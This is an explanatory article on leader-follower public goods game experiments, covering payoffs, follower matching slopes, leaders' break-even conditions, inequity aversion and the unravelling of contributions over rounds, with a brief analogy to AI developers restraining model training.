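# Why followers give less than leaders, and whether leaders then withdraw

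## The game in which one player contributes first

A public goods game is an economic experiment in which each player keeps money or puts it in a common pot that pays everyone equally. In one version, one player (the leader) contributes first, and the others (the followers) see the amount before they choose. Followers usually give more when the leader gives more, but still less than the leader gave, so leaders earn less than followers. In several experiments, the leaders' contributions fell over the rounds.

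Economists use the game to model situations in which each person gains by holding back but everyone loses if all do. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, had in mind tax evasion, corruption and company culture, where politicians and managers set a visible example. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the AI developer Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January 2027. A developer that restrains itself first may fall behind any rival that does not do the same, which gives it a reason to abandon its restraint.

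### Payoffs

At the start of each round every player receives the same sum, the endowment, usually in tokens that the experimenter later exchanges for cash. Each player's earnings for the round are:

earnings = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions

The total includes the player's own contribution. Here m is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player receives for every unit anyone contributes.

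In a group of four with m at 0.4, a player who contributes one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The other three players also receive 0.4 each, so the group turns one token into 1.6. A player who cares only about money does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do, as long as m is below 1. But the group earns most when everybody gives everything, provided m times the number of players is above 1. Both conditions must hold for there to be a dilemma, so with four players m must be between 0.25 and 1.

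With 20 tokens each, the earnings come out as follows.

| Contributions | Total in the pot | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four give 20 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody gives anything | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the leader gives 20 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Leader gives 20, each follower 15 | 65 | 26 | 31 |

Gächter and Renner used these parameters, as did Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games*. The temptation to hold back is large even when everyone else cooperates fully. If the other three give 20, a follower earns 44 by keeping everything and 32 by also giving 20.

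The last row of the table is closest to what happens in the laboratory. Because the pot pays everyone the same, two players' earnings in a round differ by the same amount as their contributions. Followers who give 5 tokens less than the leader earn 5 tokens more. Gächter and Renner call the leader's shortfall the "leader's curse", and it arises whenever followers give less than the leader. Earning less than the followers doesn't mean that the leader would have done better without leading. The leader in the last row earns 26, against 20 in a group where nobody gives. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled results from many studies and found that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a group without a leader.

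Letting one player contribute first doesn't change the payoff formula. The leader can't punish, exclude or reward anyone unless the experimenter adds that power. If all players were selfish and knew that the others were too, the order of moves wouldn't matter. Followers would keep all their money whatever the leader gave, the leader would foresee this and give nothing, and the pot would stay empty. Real players put money in the pot with or without a leader, so the leader's example can influence how much they give.

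*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) collects the individual decisions from 14 studies, in which endowments ranged from 9 to 100 tokens and m from 0.2 to 0.8. How much a group can gain depends on its size as well as on m. When m is 0.5, a token in the pot is worth a total of 1.5 tokens to a group of three and 3 tokens to a group of six.

### Rounds, groups and roles

Most of these experiments repeat the game for ten to twenty rounds, with a new endowment each time. Players learn the outcome after each round, so leaders can see how closely followers matched their contribution and react in the next round. In the final round, followers have no future cooperation to protect, so any who still respond to the leader's example must have some reason other than strategy.

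In a fixed group, the same people play together in every round. In random rematching, a computer forms new groups before each round. Members of a fixed group share a history, so generosity in round two can be rewarded in round three, and a leader who gives less may be responding to these particular followers. Rematching weakens both motives. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove learning, since a player who meets several stingy groups in a row may expect the next one to be stingy too.

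Members of a fixed group influence one another, so the whole group counts as one independent observation. Gächter and Renner recruited 96 students, who made ten contribution decisions each, but this gave them only 24 independent groups, 12 with a leader and 12 without. Chen and colleagues had eight fixed groups with assigned leaders. Leaders in those groups gave 10.3 tokens on average and followers gave 7.0, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An experiment of this size can easily miss a real difference, and a difference in how fast two sets of people change their behaviour is harder to detect than a difference in averages.

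Experimenters usually pick the leader at random, because people who volunteer to go first may be more generous or more hopeful than the rest, and the experiment would then measure their character together with the effect of leading. The study by Chen and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. In some fixed groups the computer assigned the role, while in others it offered the role to a randomly drawn candidate, who could decline. Candidates who accepted gave 14.2 tokens on average, about four more than assigned leaders. Gächter and Renner also kept the word "leader" out of their instructions and referred only to the participant who decides first, so that players wouldn't bring along ideas about status or duty.

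Even when the group is fixed, some experimenters keep one leader for the whole session and others rotate the role; Chen and colleagues redrew the leader every round. Levati (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found no significant difference in contributions between fixed and rotating leadership. However, Eichenseer's pooled results suggest that leadership is less effective when the leader changes often, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin also found higher contributions under a fixed leader. The pooled comparisons use more groups, but they partly compare experiments that also differed in other ways. Whatever the effect on average contributions, the distinction matters for studying withdrawal because only a fixed leader leads the same people round after round.

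The comparison group usually has no leader, and everyone contributes at the same time without seeing what others give. Comparing the two kinds of group shows whether having a leader raised contributions. Contributions tend to fall over the rounds in leaderless groups too, so a decline in leaders' contributions isn't by itself evidence that leading discouraged them.

### How far followers match

Conditional cooperation means giving more when others give more, or when one expects them to. The standard evidence comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), in which students in Zurich filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount the other three group members might give. The students played once, so nobody could give to earn goodwill for a later round. Half of them entered contributions that rose with those of the others.

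Few of those students fully matched the others' contributions. Most of the entries that weren't exact matches were lower, and Fischbacher and colleagues described the typical pattern as conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias". A self-serving conditional cooperator gives more when others give more, but somewhat less than they do, whereas a free rider gives nothing whatever the others do. Someone who gives 8 tokens when the others give 10, and 15 when they give 20, is cooperating but also benefiting from the others' larger contributions.

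Two easily confused numbers describe how closely followers match a leader. The matching ratio is the followers' average contribution divided by the leader's. Eichenseer puts it at about 79 per cent across studies. The matching slope, s, is how much a follower's contribution rises when the leader gives one unit more. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate it at about 0.7.

The two would be equal if followers gave nothing in response to a leader who gave nothing, but they usually give a little. In the simplest of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates, for groups with a fixed leader, a follower gives about 9 per cent of the endowment plus 0.68 units for each unit from the leader. For an endowment of 20 tokens that line gives:

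| Leader gives | Follower gives, on average | Matching ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 | – |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 15.3 | 0.77 |

The slope is the same in every row, but the ratio drops. Followers may fully match a leader who gives little, while the most generous leaders fall furthest behind their followers in earnings. A leader therefore can't tell from a ratio of 79 per cent how much one more token will bring in. That depends on the slope, which varies between settings. Chen and colleagues found a slope of about 0.53 across all their groups with a leader.

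Neither slope measures only cause and effect. Leaders and followers both tend to give a lot in groups with a good history and little in groups with a bad one, so their contributions would move together even if followers ignored the leader's latest choice. Gächter and Renner found that after the first round, followers' expectations of one another depended more on other followers' past contributions than on the leader's latest one. A slope of 0.7 estimated over many rounds may therefore overstate how much more followers would give if the leader suddenly gave more in round eight.

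### What withdrawal can mean

Researchers who write that leaders withdraw, or don't, have measured different things.

The simplest measure of withdrawal is whether leaders give less over time. Gächter and Renner saw this in their experiment and suggested that leaders gave less to relieve the unpleasant feeling of being exploited. The leaders' contributions in each round are enough to show the decline but not to explain it, since followers and players in groups without a leader also give less as the rounds go by.

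Other researchers ask whether leaders' contributions fall faster than followers' do. Suppose a leader starts at 14 tokens and ends at 10, while the followers' average goes from 11 to 7. Both have cut back by 4 tokens, so the gap between them is still 3. If the leader had ended at 8 instead, the gap would have narrowed to 1, and the leader would have cut back faster. Eisenkopf and Kölpin compared the two rates in their pooled data and found no difference. Their result is compatible with Gächter and Renner's observation that leaders' contributions fall, but it counts against the idea that leaders have a reason to cut back that followers lack, or at least against that reason having much effect on how much they give.

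Here too, whether followers retreat faster than the leader depends on the unit. In the example, leader and followers cut their contributions by the same number of tokens, but that is a 29 per cent fall for the leader and a 36 per cent fall for the followers, so the matching ratio drops from 0.79 to 0.70. Eisenkopf and Kölpin measured changes as shares of the endowment, which is equivalent to counting tokens, so on their measure the example shows no difference in speed.

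Finally, a player may refuse to lead. Most experiments that track contributions can't show this, because an assigned leader can't resign and can only give less. Refusal can be observed when the experimenter asks players whether they will lead. When Chen and colleagues used fixed groups in which a refusal meant having no leader, candidates turned the role down in 33 of 80 cases. Levati found that only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when the choice was theirs, although groups with a leader were much more efficient.

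A player who declines to lead after leading before and seeing the followers give too little may be withdrawing in response. But some players decline without ever having led, perhaps because going second looks more comfortable, and they can't be reacting to followers who gave too little. An overall refusal rate doesn't separate these cases, because that requires knowing what happened to each player in earlier rounds.

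## Theory: when leading pays and why it can still unravel

### Selfish players

Selfish followers keep everything, and a selfish leader who foresees this does the same. This is backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision back to the first. It also rules out contributions when players repeat the game a fixed number of times. Nobody has goodwill to protect in the final round, so everyone keeps everything. That removes the reason for generosity in the round before, and so on back to round one.

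The argument depends on players knowing where they stand in the order. Gallice and Monzon showed that selfish players may all contribute if they choose one after another, see some of the earlier choices and don't know their own position. A player who might be early has a reason to contribute, because later players may stop contributing if they see that somebody has kept the money. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023), an experiment based on this model, also includes the case where players know their positions. Full contribution should then unravel, since those near the end gain by free riding. Everyone in a leader–follower experiment knows who goes first, so uncertainty about position can't explain why people give there.

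### Why a first mover might give little

In the standard game, every token in the pot is worth the same. With many public goods, each additional unit adds less value than the one before, as when a second street lamp on a road adds less than the first. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990; final version 1994) analyses two players who contribute to a good of this kind.

A player acting alone would contribute until one more token returned just one token's worth of benefit. A selfish follower wants the same total, so they add only enough to the leader's contribution to reach it. If the follower would give 10 alone and the leader gives 4, the follower gives 6. Each token the leader gives reduces the follower's contribution by one, so the matching slope is −1 until the follower's contribution reaches zero.

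A leader facing such a follower can gain by giving nothing. In Varian's example, a total of G is worth a × ln G to a player, who would give a tokens if nobody else gave any. Suppose a is 1 for the leader and b for the follower. If only the leader gives, the leader gives 1 token and ends up with ln 1 − 1 = −1. If the leader gives nothing, the follower gives b tokens and the leader ends up with ln b. The leader therefore does better by free riding if b is above 1/e (about 0.37), which holds unless the follower cares much less about the good than the leader does.

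If both players chose at the same time, the keener one would contribute everything, because their threat to give nothing wouldn't be credible. A player who goes first can commit to giving nothing. When a keen leader does this to a less keen follower, the leader gains but total contributions fall.

In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested Varian's model with 192 students in Nottingham. The students played in pairs for 15 rounds, with 17 tokens each and a new random partner each round. One member of each pair, the high-value player, earned more from the shared account than the other. In the first version of the game, the model implies that the high-value player should give nothing when moving first and leave the low-value player to give 6 tokens.

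| Order of moves | Total predicted | Total observed | High-value player's predicted points | High-value player's actual points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 | 1,289 |
| Low-value player first | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 | 1,293 |
| High-value player first | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 | 1,203 |

The total was lowest when the high-value player went first, as Varian had predicted, but high-value players earned less in that order than in either of the others. One reason is that second movers were willing to lose money to punish a stingy first mover. When the low-value player went first, the second mover gave less than the most profitable amount in 49 per cent of games. Across both orders, about two thirds of such punishments followed a first contribution of 0, 1 or 2 tokens.

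In the second version, the low-value player got so little from the good that the high-value player was expected to provide all of it, whoever went first. A high-value player who went first was therefore like a leader whose follower free rides. Second movers could have helped provide the good, but they rarely did. When the high-value player went first, the high-value player earned 1,164 points on average and the low-value player 1,373, close to the 1,150 and 1,470 predicted for selfish players. When the low-value player went first, the high-value player earned 1,321 and the low-value player 1,219. Each player earned about 155 points more by going second.

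These followers were readier to punish first movers who gave little than to reward those who gave a lot, so a generous first mover in such a game has little to gain from the follower's sense of fairness. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) then let players influence the order of moves. Their participants avoided the order in which a high-value player commits to giving little, and tended to delay their contributions.

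### When another token pays for itself

In the standard game, unlike in Varian's, a selfish follower gives nothing, no matter how much the leader gives. A positive matching slope therefore comes from followers' willingness to cooperate, and even a selfish leader can make money from that willingness.

Suppose each of the n − 1 followers gives a fixed amount c plus s tokens for each token from the leader. A leader who gives L then earns:

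leader's earnings = endowment − L + m × [L + (n − 1) × (c + sL)]

Giving one more token costs the leader 1, returns m directly and brings in (n − 1) × s tokens from the followers, each worth m to the leader. The extra token pays for itself when m + (n − 1)ms is greater than 1. Rearranging gives the lowest slope at which the leader breaks even:

s* = (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m)

With four players and m at 0.4, s* is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. The leader loses 0.6 on each extra token it gives and gets back 0.4 for each token the three followers add, so the followers must add 1.5 tokens between them for the leader to break even. The fixed amount c drops out of the formula because followers give it whatever the leader does, so the slope, not the matching ratio, determines whether giving more pays.

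The threshold varies a great deal between the games that experimenters have used.

| Players | m | Break-even slope s* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Whenever the group as a whole gains from contributions (mn > 1), s* is below 1, so leading would always pay if followers matched every extra token in full. With partial matching at a slope of about 0.7, close to Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimate, leading pays in most of these games but not in the one with six players and m at 0.2.

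A leader can profit from leading and still earn less than each follower, by exactly the difference in their contributions. If the leader gives all 20 tokens and three followers give 15.8 each, the 79 per cent that Eichenseer found on average, the pot holds 67.4 tokens and pays everyone 26.96. The leader earns only this payout, while each follower has also kept 4.2 tokens and earns 31.16. The leader therefore earns 4.2 tokens less than each follower, but 6.96 more than the 20 everyone earns when nobody gives.

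That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of leading, because followers usually give a little even when the leader gives nothing. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimated line implies that giving 20 tokens instead of nothing raises the leader's earnings from 22.1 tokens to 26.4 and each follower's from 20.4 to 31.1. The leader gains 4.2 tokens and each follower gains 10.7, so the leader goes from 1.8 tokens ahead of each follower to 4.7 behind.

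### What the leader has to believe

A leader has to choose before seeing how the followers respond, so the choice depends on the slope the leader expects. Cartwright, Lovett and Stepanova (2017), in *The first follower effect in a public good game*, modelled this choice with two kinds of player. Conditional cooperators copy the average contribution of those who moved before them, while strategists maximise their own earnings. A strategist who leads believes that each follower is a conditional cooperator with probability p. Strategists who follow give nothing, so the leader expects each follower to give p tokens for every token the leader gives, which makes the expected slope p. The leader should give everything if p is above (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m) and nothing if it is below.

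This is the same threshold as s*. With m at 0.4, it is 0.5 for four players and 0.375 for five. The main text of the 2017 draft gives 2/7 and 0.25 instead, but these lower figures don't follow from the formula, and an example in the draft's appendix uses 0.5.

The correction matters because Cartwright and colleagues put the share of conditional cooperators at roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Nearly any leader who knew this would give everything if the threshold were 2/7, but at a threshold of 0.5, a leader who expects a share of 50 per cent only breaks even. Partial matching makes leading even less attractive. If 60 per cent of followers cooperate but give only 80 per cent of what the leader gives, the slope is 0.48, just below the threshold, and the leader loses money.

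Leading is also risky. Suppose each of three followers independently matches the leader in full with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives nothing. A leader who gives 20 tokens earns 8 if no follower matches, 16 if one does, 24 if two do and 32 if all three do. The leader earns 22.4 on average, compared with 20 from keeping everything. But about 35 per cent of the time the leader earns less than 20, so a cautious person might reasonably decline to lead.

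Cartwright and Lovett (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and the Marginal per Capita Return in Public Good Games*, tested whether people respond to these incentives. Participants in Kent stated how much they would give as a leader, and then as a follower for each possible contribution by the leader. Cartwright and Lovett used these answers to calculate which contribution would have earned a leader the most. With four players and m at 0.2 or 0.4, this was zero. With m at 0.8, giving all 20 tokens would have earned the leader 35 on average, compared with 22 for giving nothing.

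Participants who free rode as followers had the strongest reason to take that opportunity, but they mostly ignored it. When m was 0.8, they gave only 3.25 tokens on average as leaders, while conditional cooperators gave 9.31. If free riders were calculating how much their example would earn them, they got it wrong. They may have assumed that everyone else would free ride too.

Cartwright and colleagues found a similar gap between incentives and behaviour in their later experiment, which used groups of five, an endowment of 5 tokens and m = 0.4. In groups with a single leader, leaders who gave all 5 tokens earned 7.6 per cent more than leaders who gave nothing. Leaders still gave nothing in 37 per cent of rounds. Only five groups played this version, so the 7.6 per cent figure is rough.

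Other groups in the same experiment had two leaders who chose at the same time. Each controlled only half of the average that followers saw, and had three followers to influence instead of four. Under the model, a selfish leader in such a pair could at best break even by giving, and only if every follower was a conditional cooperator. Paired leaders who gave 5 tokens earned 11 per cent less than those who gave nothing. Yet paired leaders gave 2.89 tokens on average, about as much as the 2.71 that single leaders gave. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that a single leader dislikes sacrificing alone, and that a second leader makes the burden feel shared.

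### Leaders who dislike falling behind

Economists often represent such feelings with a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which a player's satisfaction equals their own earnings, minus α for each token by which others are ahead on average, minus β for each token by which others are behind. People usually mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. For a selfish player, both are zero.

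The β term can make followers cooperate. Giving one more token costs a follower 1 − m and reduces their advantage over anyone who gave more by one token. With m at 0.4, a follower whose β is above 0.6 would therefore rather match the others than earn more than them, if everyone else has given. The α term affects the leader, who risks earning less than the followers.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin used these preferences to explain why leaders accept the leader's curse. In their model each player gives either everything or nothing, and a share x of the population are free riders, with β at zero. The rest have a β high enough to cooperate. If x is very large, nobody follows and the leader should give nothing. In the case that matters, conditional cooperators give if the leader gives and keep their money if the leader does. Counting the endowment as 1, a leader who gives nothing then gets 1. A leader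 who gives gets:

m + m(n − 1)(1 − x) − αx

The leader gets m back from the leader's own contribution and m from each follower expected to give. The last term is the displeasure of finishing behind the free riders. The leader should give as long as

x < (mn − 1) / (α + m(n − 1))

With four players, m at 0.4 and α at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.3, so a leader should keep giving even when up to 30 per cent of the followers are likely to free ride, provided the others still follow. The leader's own β doesn't appear in the condition because a leader who gives everything can't finish ahead of anyone, so even someone who would free ride as a follower may give as a leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin conclude that some free riding is no reason for a leader to stop, as long as the contributions the leader induces make up for the loss and the displeasure.

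Followers in this model may stop cooperating before the leader has reason to, because conditional cooperators also dislike earning less than the free riders among the other followers. If α and β are both 0.8, Eisenkopf and Kölpin's formula implies that followers cooperate only while they expect fewer than about 19 per cent free riders. The leader's limit of 30 per cent then has no effect, because nobody would follow above 19 per cent. The model covers a single round in which everyone knows the share of free riders, so it can't show how a leader would react if followers cooperated less than expected.

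Teyssier (2010), in *Inequity and Risk Aversion in Sequential Public Good Games*, tested more directly whether a dislike of being behind holds leaders back. In Lyon, 118 students played once in pairs, with 10 points each and m at 0.8. The second mover had to either match the first mover's contribution exactly or give nothing. Teyssier had already used separate tasks to estimate each student's α and measure their risk aversion. For α, students said which unequal splits of 20 points they would reject, knowing that a rejection left both players with nothing. For risk aversion, they made a series of lottery choices.

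In Teyssier's model, a higher α and more aversion to risk should each lower the first mover's contribution. First movers who were more averse to risk did give less, by about one point for each extra safe choice in the lottery task. Those who expected the other student to give more also gave more. But α had no significant effect on first movers' contributions. Second movers' behaviour fitted the theory better, since those with a higher β matched more often and free rode less.

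Cartwright and Lovett's participants fit the theory even less well. Under Fehr and Schmidt's account of fairness, conditional cooperators should be less willing than selfish people to lead, since they suffer more when others don't match them. But they were more willing at both m = 0.4 and m = 0.8, giving 6.9 tokens as leaders, while free riders gave 2.6. Optimism may explain part of this, since cooperative people tend to expect others to cooperate.

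Neither experiment rules out resentment as a reason for leaders to withdraw. Participants made all their decisions before learning what anyone else had done, so no leader had yet seen followers give less. The results do weaken the idea that people hold back from the start because they expect to end up behind. Fear of losing money and low expectations of others are better supported explanations for holding back.

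### When the shortfall itself costs money

In most experiments, a leader who finishes behind the followers loses only the tokens already counted. A company may also lose customers, investors or staff to a competitor that held back less. A simple extension illustrates how this additional loss changes the break-even slope, though nobody has estimated the change from an experiment.

Suppose the leader loses a further k tokens for each token by which the followers' average contribution falls short of the leader's. When the leader gives one more token, followers give s more, so the shortfall grows by 1 − s and the leader loses an extra k(1 − s). The token pays for itself when

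m + (n − 1)ms − k(1 − s) > 1

and the break-even slope becomes

s* = (1 − m + k) / ((n − 1)m + k)

With four players and m at 0.4, the threshold rises as follows.

| Cost k of each token of shortfall | Break-even slope s* |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

As k grows, s* approaches 1, so when rivalry is fierce enough, leading is profitable only if the others match the leader nearly in full. Followers with a slope of 0.7 make leading profitable when k is zero, but not when k is above 0.8. Leading can therefore be profitable in an experiment without rivalry but lose money for a firm whose competitors are equally cooperative.

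The formula is the same as Eisenkopf and Kölpin's with k in place of α, so it has the same form whether the leader resents the gap or loses business because of it. Their condition sets the largest share of free riders that a leader can tolerate, and one minus that share is the smallest share of followers who must match. The remedies would differ, though, because a leader might get used to being behind, but that wouldn't recover the lost revenue.

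### How contributions unravel

The theory so far assumes that leaders compare costs and benefits, but a leader may simply adjust towards what the followers gave. In a common explanation for why contributions fall over the rounds, described by Kurzban et al. (2001), people are willing to give if others give similar amounts, and those who gave more than the average cut back in the next round. The economist James Andreoni called such disappointments "frustrated attempts at kindness".

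Applied to a leader, this takes two assumptions. Followers give s times the leader's contribution, with s below 1. After each round, the leader moves a fraction w of the way from the leader's own contribution towards theirs. If the leader gives L in one round, the gap is (1 − s)L, and in the next round the leader gives:

L − w(1 − s)L = L × [1 − w(1 − s)]

The leader's and followers' contributions both shrink by a constant factor each round. When s = 0.8, the factor depends on w. If w is 1, the leader copies the followers' last contribution and the factor is 0.8. If w is 0.25, the leader closes a quarter of the gap and the factor is 0.95. If w is 0, the leader never adjusts. The table shows these three cases over ten rounds in a group of four, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4.

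| | w = 1 | w = 0.25 | w = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader gives in round 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leader gives in round 2 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Leader gives in round 5 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 20 |
| Leader gives in round 10 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 20 |
| Leader's earnings over ten rounds | 232 | 258 | 272 |
| Each follower's earnings over ten rounds | 250 | 290 | 312 |

In all three columns, the followers give 80 per cent of what the leader gives. This is well above the break-even slope of 0.5, so each token the leader withdraws makes the leader poorer. In the first column, the leader tries to catch up by copying the followers' lower contributions. The followers then give 80 per cent of the new amount, which opens another gap, and cooperation nearly disappears as this repeats. Copying reduces the gap in earnings over ten rounds from 40 tokens to 18, but the leader earns 40 tokens less than one who never adjusts.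 That would make sense only for a leader who minds each token of the gap more than losing 1.8 tokens of their own earnings.

How quickly leaders adjust therefore matters as much as how closely followers match them. When followers have a slope of 0.8, contributions can stay high for ten rounds under a patient leader but mostly disappear under an impatient one. Closer matching also slows the decline. With a slope of 0.95, even a leader who copied the followers exactly would still give 12.6 tokens in round ten, as much as the patient leader in the table.

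In this model, the leader's contribution falls faster than the followers' in tokens but not in percentage terms, because the matching ratio stays at 0.8. With w at 0.25, the leader gives 7.4 tokens less in round ten than in round one, and each follower gives 5.9 less. Eisenkopf and Kölpin find that leaders and followers cut back at the same rate, measured as a share of the endowment, which counts against this simple version. Followers may be giving less over time for reasons of their own, such as disappointment with one another, which the model can't capture because s never changes.

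It also lacks a floor. If followers give something even when the leader gives nothing, the decline stops where leader and followers give the same amount. On Eisenkopf and Kölpin's line, followers give 1.8 tokens when the leader gives none and 0.68 more for each token the leader gives, so the decline stops at about 5.5 tokens out of 20.

The rule for the leader is also crude. Real leaders may revise what they expect of their followers, raise their contribution to see whether the others respond, or notice that cutting back lowers their own earnings. A leader who noticed this would stop cutting back if the followers' slope was above s*, unless they cared more about not being behind than about the money. When the slope is below s*, cutting back is profitable, so resentment isn't needed to explain it. An observer can't tell from a falling contribution alone whether a leader is cutting losses or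 giving up money to avoid being behind. They would also need to know the followers' slope and what the leader expected it to be.

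## Experiments that measure how far people match others

In ordinary play, it is hard to measure how much more a follower is willing to give for each extra token the leader gives. A follower who gives 8 tokens after the leader gives 10 may be unwilling to give more, or may be giving as much as 8 only to keep the leader generous in the next round. When everyone contributes at the same time, people may also give little because they expect the others to give little.

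### The strategy method

Economists separate these motives with the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Each player states in advance what they would do in every possible situation, and the experimenter carries out the choice for the one that occurs.

Fischbacher and colleagues adapted the method to public goods with 44 students in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then determined which member's table would count in each group, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member had written 5 in the row for 6, the fourth gave 5 and the pot held 23. Any row could affect real earnings,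 so students had a reason to take all of them seriously.

In the row for 10, a student writes how much they would give if the others gave 10. An optimist and a pessimist who are equally willing to match will therefore write the same number. Because there is only one round, neither can hope to encourage generosity later. A student who cared only about money would write 0 in every row.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, used the same table with 140 students, also in Zurich, and found a similar mix of types.

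| Type of schedule | 44 students (2001) | 140 students (2010) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperator: gives more when others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider: zero in every row | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped: rises, then falls | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

In the 2001 experiment, the hump-shaped group matched the others closely up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Of the 22 conditional cooperators, only four matched the others' contribution exactly in every row, and only 12 per cent of the group's entries were higher than that contribution.

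Averaged over all 140 students, including the free riders, the schedule in the later experiment was close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution

The average student would give 5.2 tokens if the others gave 10, and 9.5 if they gave 20, a slope of about 0.4. This is well below the 0.7 that Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated from repeated games with leaders, and below the 0.5 at which a leader would break even in a game with these payoffs. If followers responded to a leader along this line, the leader would lose about 0.09 tokens for each extra token they gave.

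### From schedules to falling contributions

Fischbacher and Gächter also had the same students play ten rounds of the ordinary game, in groups that a computer reshuffled every round. In each round, students guessed what the others would give on average, and earned a little extra if they were close. The researchers could then predict each student's contribution by looking up the guess in that student's table. Half of the sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds. The order made no significant difference to the tables, which suggests that ten rounds of experience didn't change how far students were willing to match others.

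Contributions fell in all six sessions, by about 0.64 tokens a round on average. But students gave more than their tables predicted. Setting aside those with unclassifiable schedules, the best estimate was:

contribution = 0.443 × table entry + 0.545 × guess − 0.318

A student who expected the others to give 8, and whose table listed 4 in that row, would therefore give about 5.8. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that students gave extra to keep others in the room expecting high contributions, even though their groups kept changing. The tables predicted contributions better in the second half of the game, which fits that idea. It also suggests that one-time schedules understate how much people match when more rounds remain, which may partly explain why slopes from repeated games are higher.

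Students updated their guesses slowly, with each new guess equal to roughly 57 per cent of the old guess plus 42 per cent of what the others had just given. To find out whether guesses or schedules caused the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with different kinds of player. Simulated players who gave exactly what they guessed others would give kept giving about 8 tokens, the level at which the real students had started, so the way students updated their guesses did not cause the decline by itself. Simulated players with the students' real schedules and way of updating guesses closely reproduced the observed decline.

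The average schedule shows why partial matching is enough to make contributions fall. If everyone followed it and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, a group that started at 8 tokens would give 4.4 in the second round and 2.8 in the third, and would settle at about 1.7. The real decline was slower because students only partly revised their guesses about others' contributions and gave more than their tables predicted. Slow revision has the same effect as a small w in the unravelling model.

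When Fischbacher and Gächter gave every simulated player the average schedule, contributions fell almost as they had with the real mix of types, except in the last rounds. They conclude that cooperation would unravel even without free riders, who only speed it up. The simulation supports this less directly than it seems to, because the average schedule includes the free riders' zeros, which flatten its slope. The conclusion still holds for any group of conditional cooperators who match only in part, but their contributions would fall more slowly.

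In this account, people cut back because they see others giving less than they expected. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation* by withholding feedback from some players. In Bari, 36 people played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with m at 0.5, and guessed their partners' contributions in each round. Half learned after every round what their partners had given and what they themselves had earned, while the other half learned nothing until the end.

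| Per cent of endowment | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution in round 1 | 35 | 39 |
| Contribution in round 10 | 14 | 47 |
| Average contribution, all rounds | 24 | 41 |
| Average guess about partners, all rounds | 33 | 51 |

Contributions didn't fall in the half of participants who got no feedback. They couldn't influence their partners' later choices, so anyone giving only for strategic reasons should have given nothing, yet this half gave more than the half with feedback. In both halves, people gave 8 to 10 percentage points less than they expected their partners to give. Those with feedback kept overestimating their partners to the end, and Neugebauer and colleagues think contributions would have fallen faster without this optimism.

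The experiment was small, with only six independent groups in the half that got feedback. People without feedback didn't learn what their partners gave or how much they themselves earned. The decline in the half with feedback could therefore come from disappointment with partners or from people noticing that giving lost them money.

### Matching one leader, and matching when the pot pays less

The Zurich tables measure responses to the average of three other people, but a follower responds to one leader and may think one person's example deserves more or less weight than an average. The Kent experiment, which *Leadership and conditional cooperation in public good games* (Cartwright and Lovett, 2013) described in an early version, compared the two situations directly. Of its 96 participants, 65 filled in tables for a game with one leader and three followers, and 31 for the Zurich game. All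 of them filled in tables for three values of m.

| m | Conditional cooperators, one leader | Their average slope | Conditional cooperators, average of three | Their average slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.62 | 42% | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.63 | 71% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 54% | 0.70 | 71% | 0.83 |

Conditional cooperators seem to follow a single leader less closely than they follow an average. However, participants also matched less in their second and third games, and once Cartwright and Lovett allowed for this, neither m nor the type of game had a significant effect on conditional cooperators' slopes. With so few people in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The slopes in the table cover only conditional cooperators. At m = 0.4, 63 per cent of followers were conditional cooperators, with a slope of 0.63, so they add only about 0.4 to the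 average follower's slope.

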